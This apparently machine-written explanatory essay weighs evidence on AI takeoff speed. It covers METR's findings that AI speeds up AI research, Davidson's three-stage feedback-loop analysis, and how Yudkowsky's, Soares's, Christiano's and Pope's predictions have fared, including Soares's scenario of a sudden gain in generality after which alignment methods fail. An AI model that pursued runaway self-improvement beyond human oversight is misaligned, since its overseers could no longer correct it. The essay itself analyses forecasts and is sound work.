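Naam's claim about growth is therefore more damaging to the forecasts. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. These figures cover only four months at one company, and METR found the acceleration at another. Naam urges Anthropic to publish similar figures, which could answer the question.

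### Will the speed-up feed itself?

Forecasters disagree about what happens if AI takes over the rest of AI research. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. The project's leaders have since updated their forecast and still expect AI to take off fairly soon. Naam thinks such forecasts extrapolate from the wrong data.

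In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether the feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even with fixed computing power. Yudkowsky asked a similar question in 2013 about whether each improvement takes more work than the last. Davidson divides the loop into three stages and considers what METR's results show about each.

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
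|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases the total research effort | Slightly stronger, though a shortage of computing power could still become a limit |
| More effort produces more capable AI | A bit stronger |

The middle stage is the least certain. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. But computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, so nobody could find them without more computing power. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

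Davidson now thinks an accelerating feedback loop is more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way". If he is right about the cap, AI research could become several times faster and then stay at that pace, without runaway growth.

### How the predictions have fared

The people who argued about evolution made different predictions about jumps and about accelerations.

| Person | Prediction | Record up to late 2026 |
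|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A sudden rise once AI becomes general enough or improves itself | AI speeds up AI research, but no sudden rise has followed |
| Soares | A sudden gain in generality, after which alignment methods fail | Gains are fastest on checkable tasks, and judgement lags |
| Christiano | Weaker systems come first, and progress accelerates over several years | A good match so far |
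| Pope | No jump like the human one, but a speed-up when AI does much of the research | A good match so far, though the speed-up is small |

Christiano's prediction has done best. AI began to help with research while it was still poor at choosing research questions, and this roughly doubled the pace of research at one company. If Mythos was a jump, it was a jump of about five months. But this evidence comes from tests, which reveal little about how quickly world output doubles, the measure Christiano uses to define a slow takeoff.

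The lack of large jumps so far is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may seem, because he said in 2021 that he would not be very surprised by either stagnation or a leap. Suppose Christiano had given this outcome a 90% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 60%. It would then shift the odds towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.5. Yudkowsky also expects the sudden rise to come when AI can improve itself with little human help, and METR's results on judgement suggest that AI has not reached that stage.

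Pope expects the sharp speed-up around the time AI contributes more to research than people do. Whether AI has reached that point depends on the measure. By METR's and Cotra's rough figures, AI already supplies far more labour than Anthropic's researchers but less than half of the progress. A twofold change fits Pope's forecast that a speed-up from AI research would be much less abrupt than the one from human culture. It does not test his claim that developers waste little learning, because the main models measured still lose most of what they learn in use.

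AI models have improved unevenly so far, which is some evidence against Soares's prediction. If general skill carried over easily between fields, models that had improved so much at mathematics and programming should also have become good at judging arguments and designing tests. Soares could answer that models have not yet reached the point where skills carry over, and no measurement of today's models can rule that out.

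### What the human case can still add

AI's own record is far better evidence than human evolution for forecasting the next year of AI progress. It comes from the process being forecast, and we can use it to tell a jump from a change of pace, which we can rarely do with fossils and stone tools.

Even so, direct measurements have predicted the size of the next change poorly. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Both forecasts were too low, even though nothing unfamiliar had happened.

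A trend gives even less warning of a new mechanism. Among the hypothetical apes that learned from their elders, the stock of skills only doubled in the step before it grew a thousandfold. Among those that came to depend on nuts, there was no sign that copying would improve before it began to.

At least two AI abilities might change in this way. Models could begin to keep most of what they learn while being used, or they could learn to judge new ideas without an outside check. Either change would remove a limit on nearly all the systems in Epoch AI's and METR's data. Human history gives some reason to think that removing a limit on learning can matter a great deal, which is a reason to track these two abilities separately from the overall index.

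The human case deserves more weight in longer-range forecasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a limit disappears within a year, and that the human case raises the chance of a jump if it does from 40% to 50%. The human case then adds one percentage point to the one-year forecast. If the chance that the limit disappears within ten years is 60%, the human case adds six points to the ten-year forecast.
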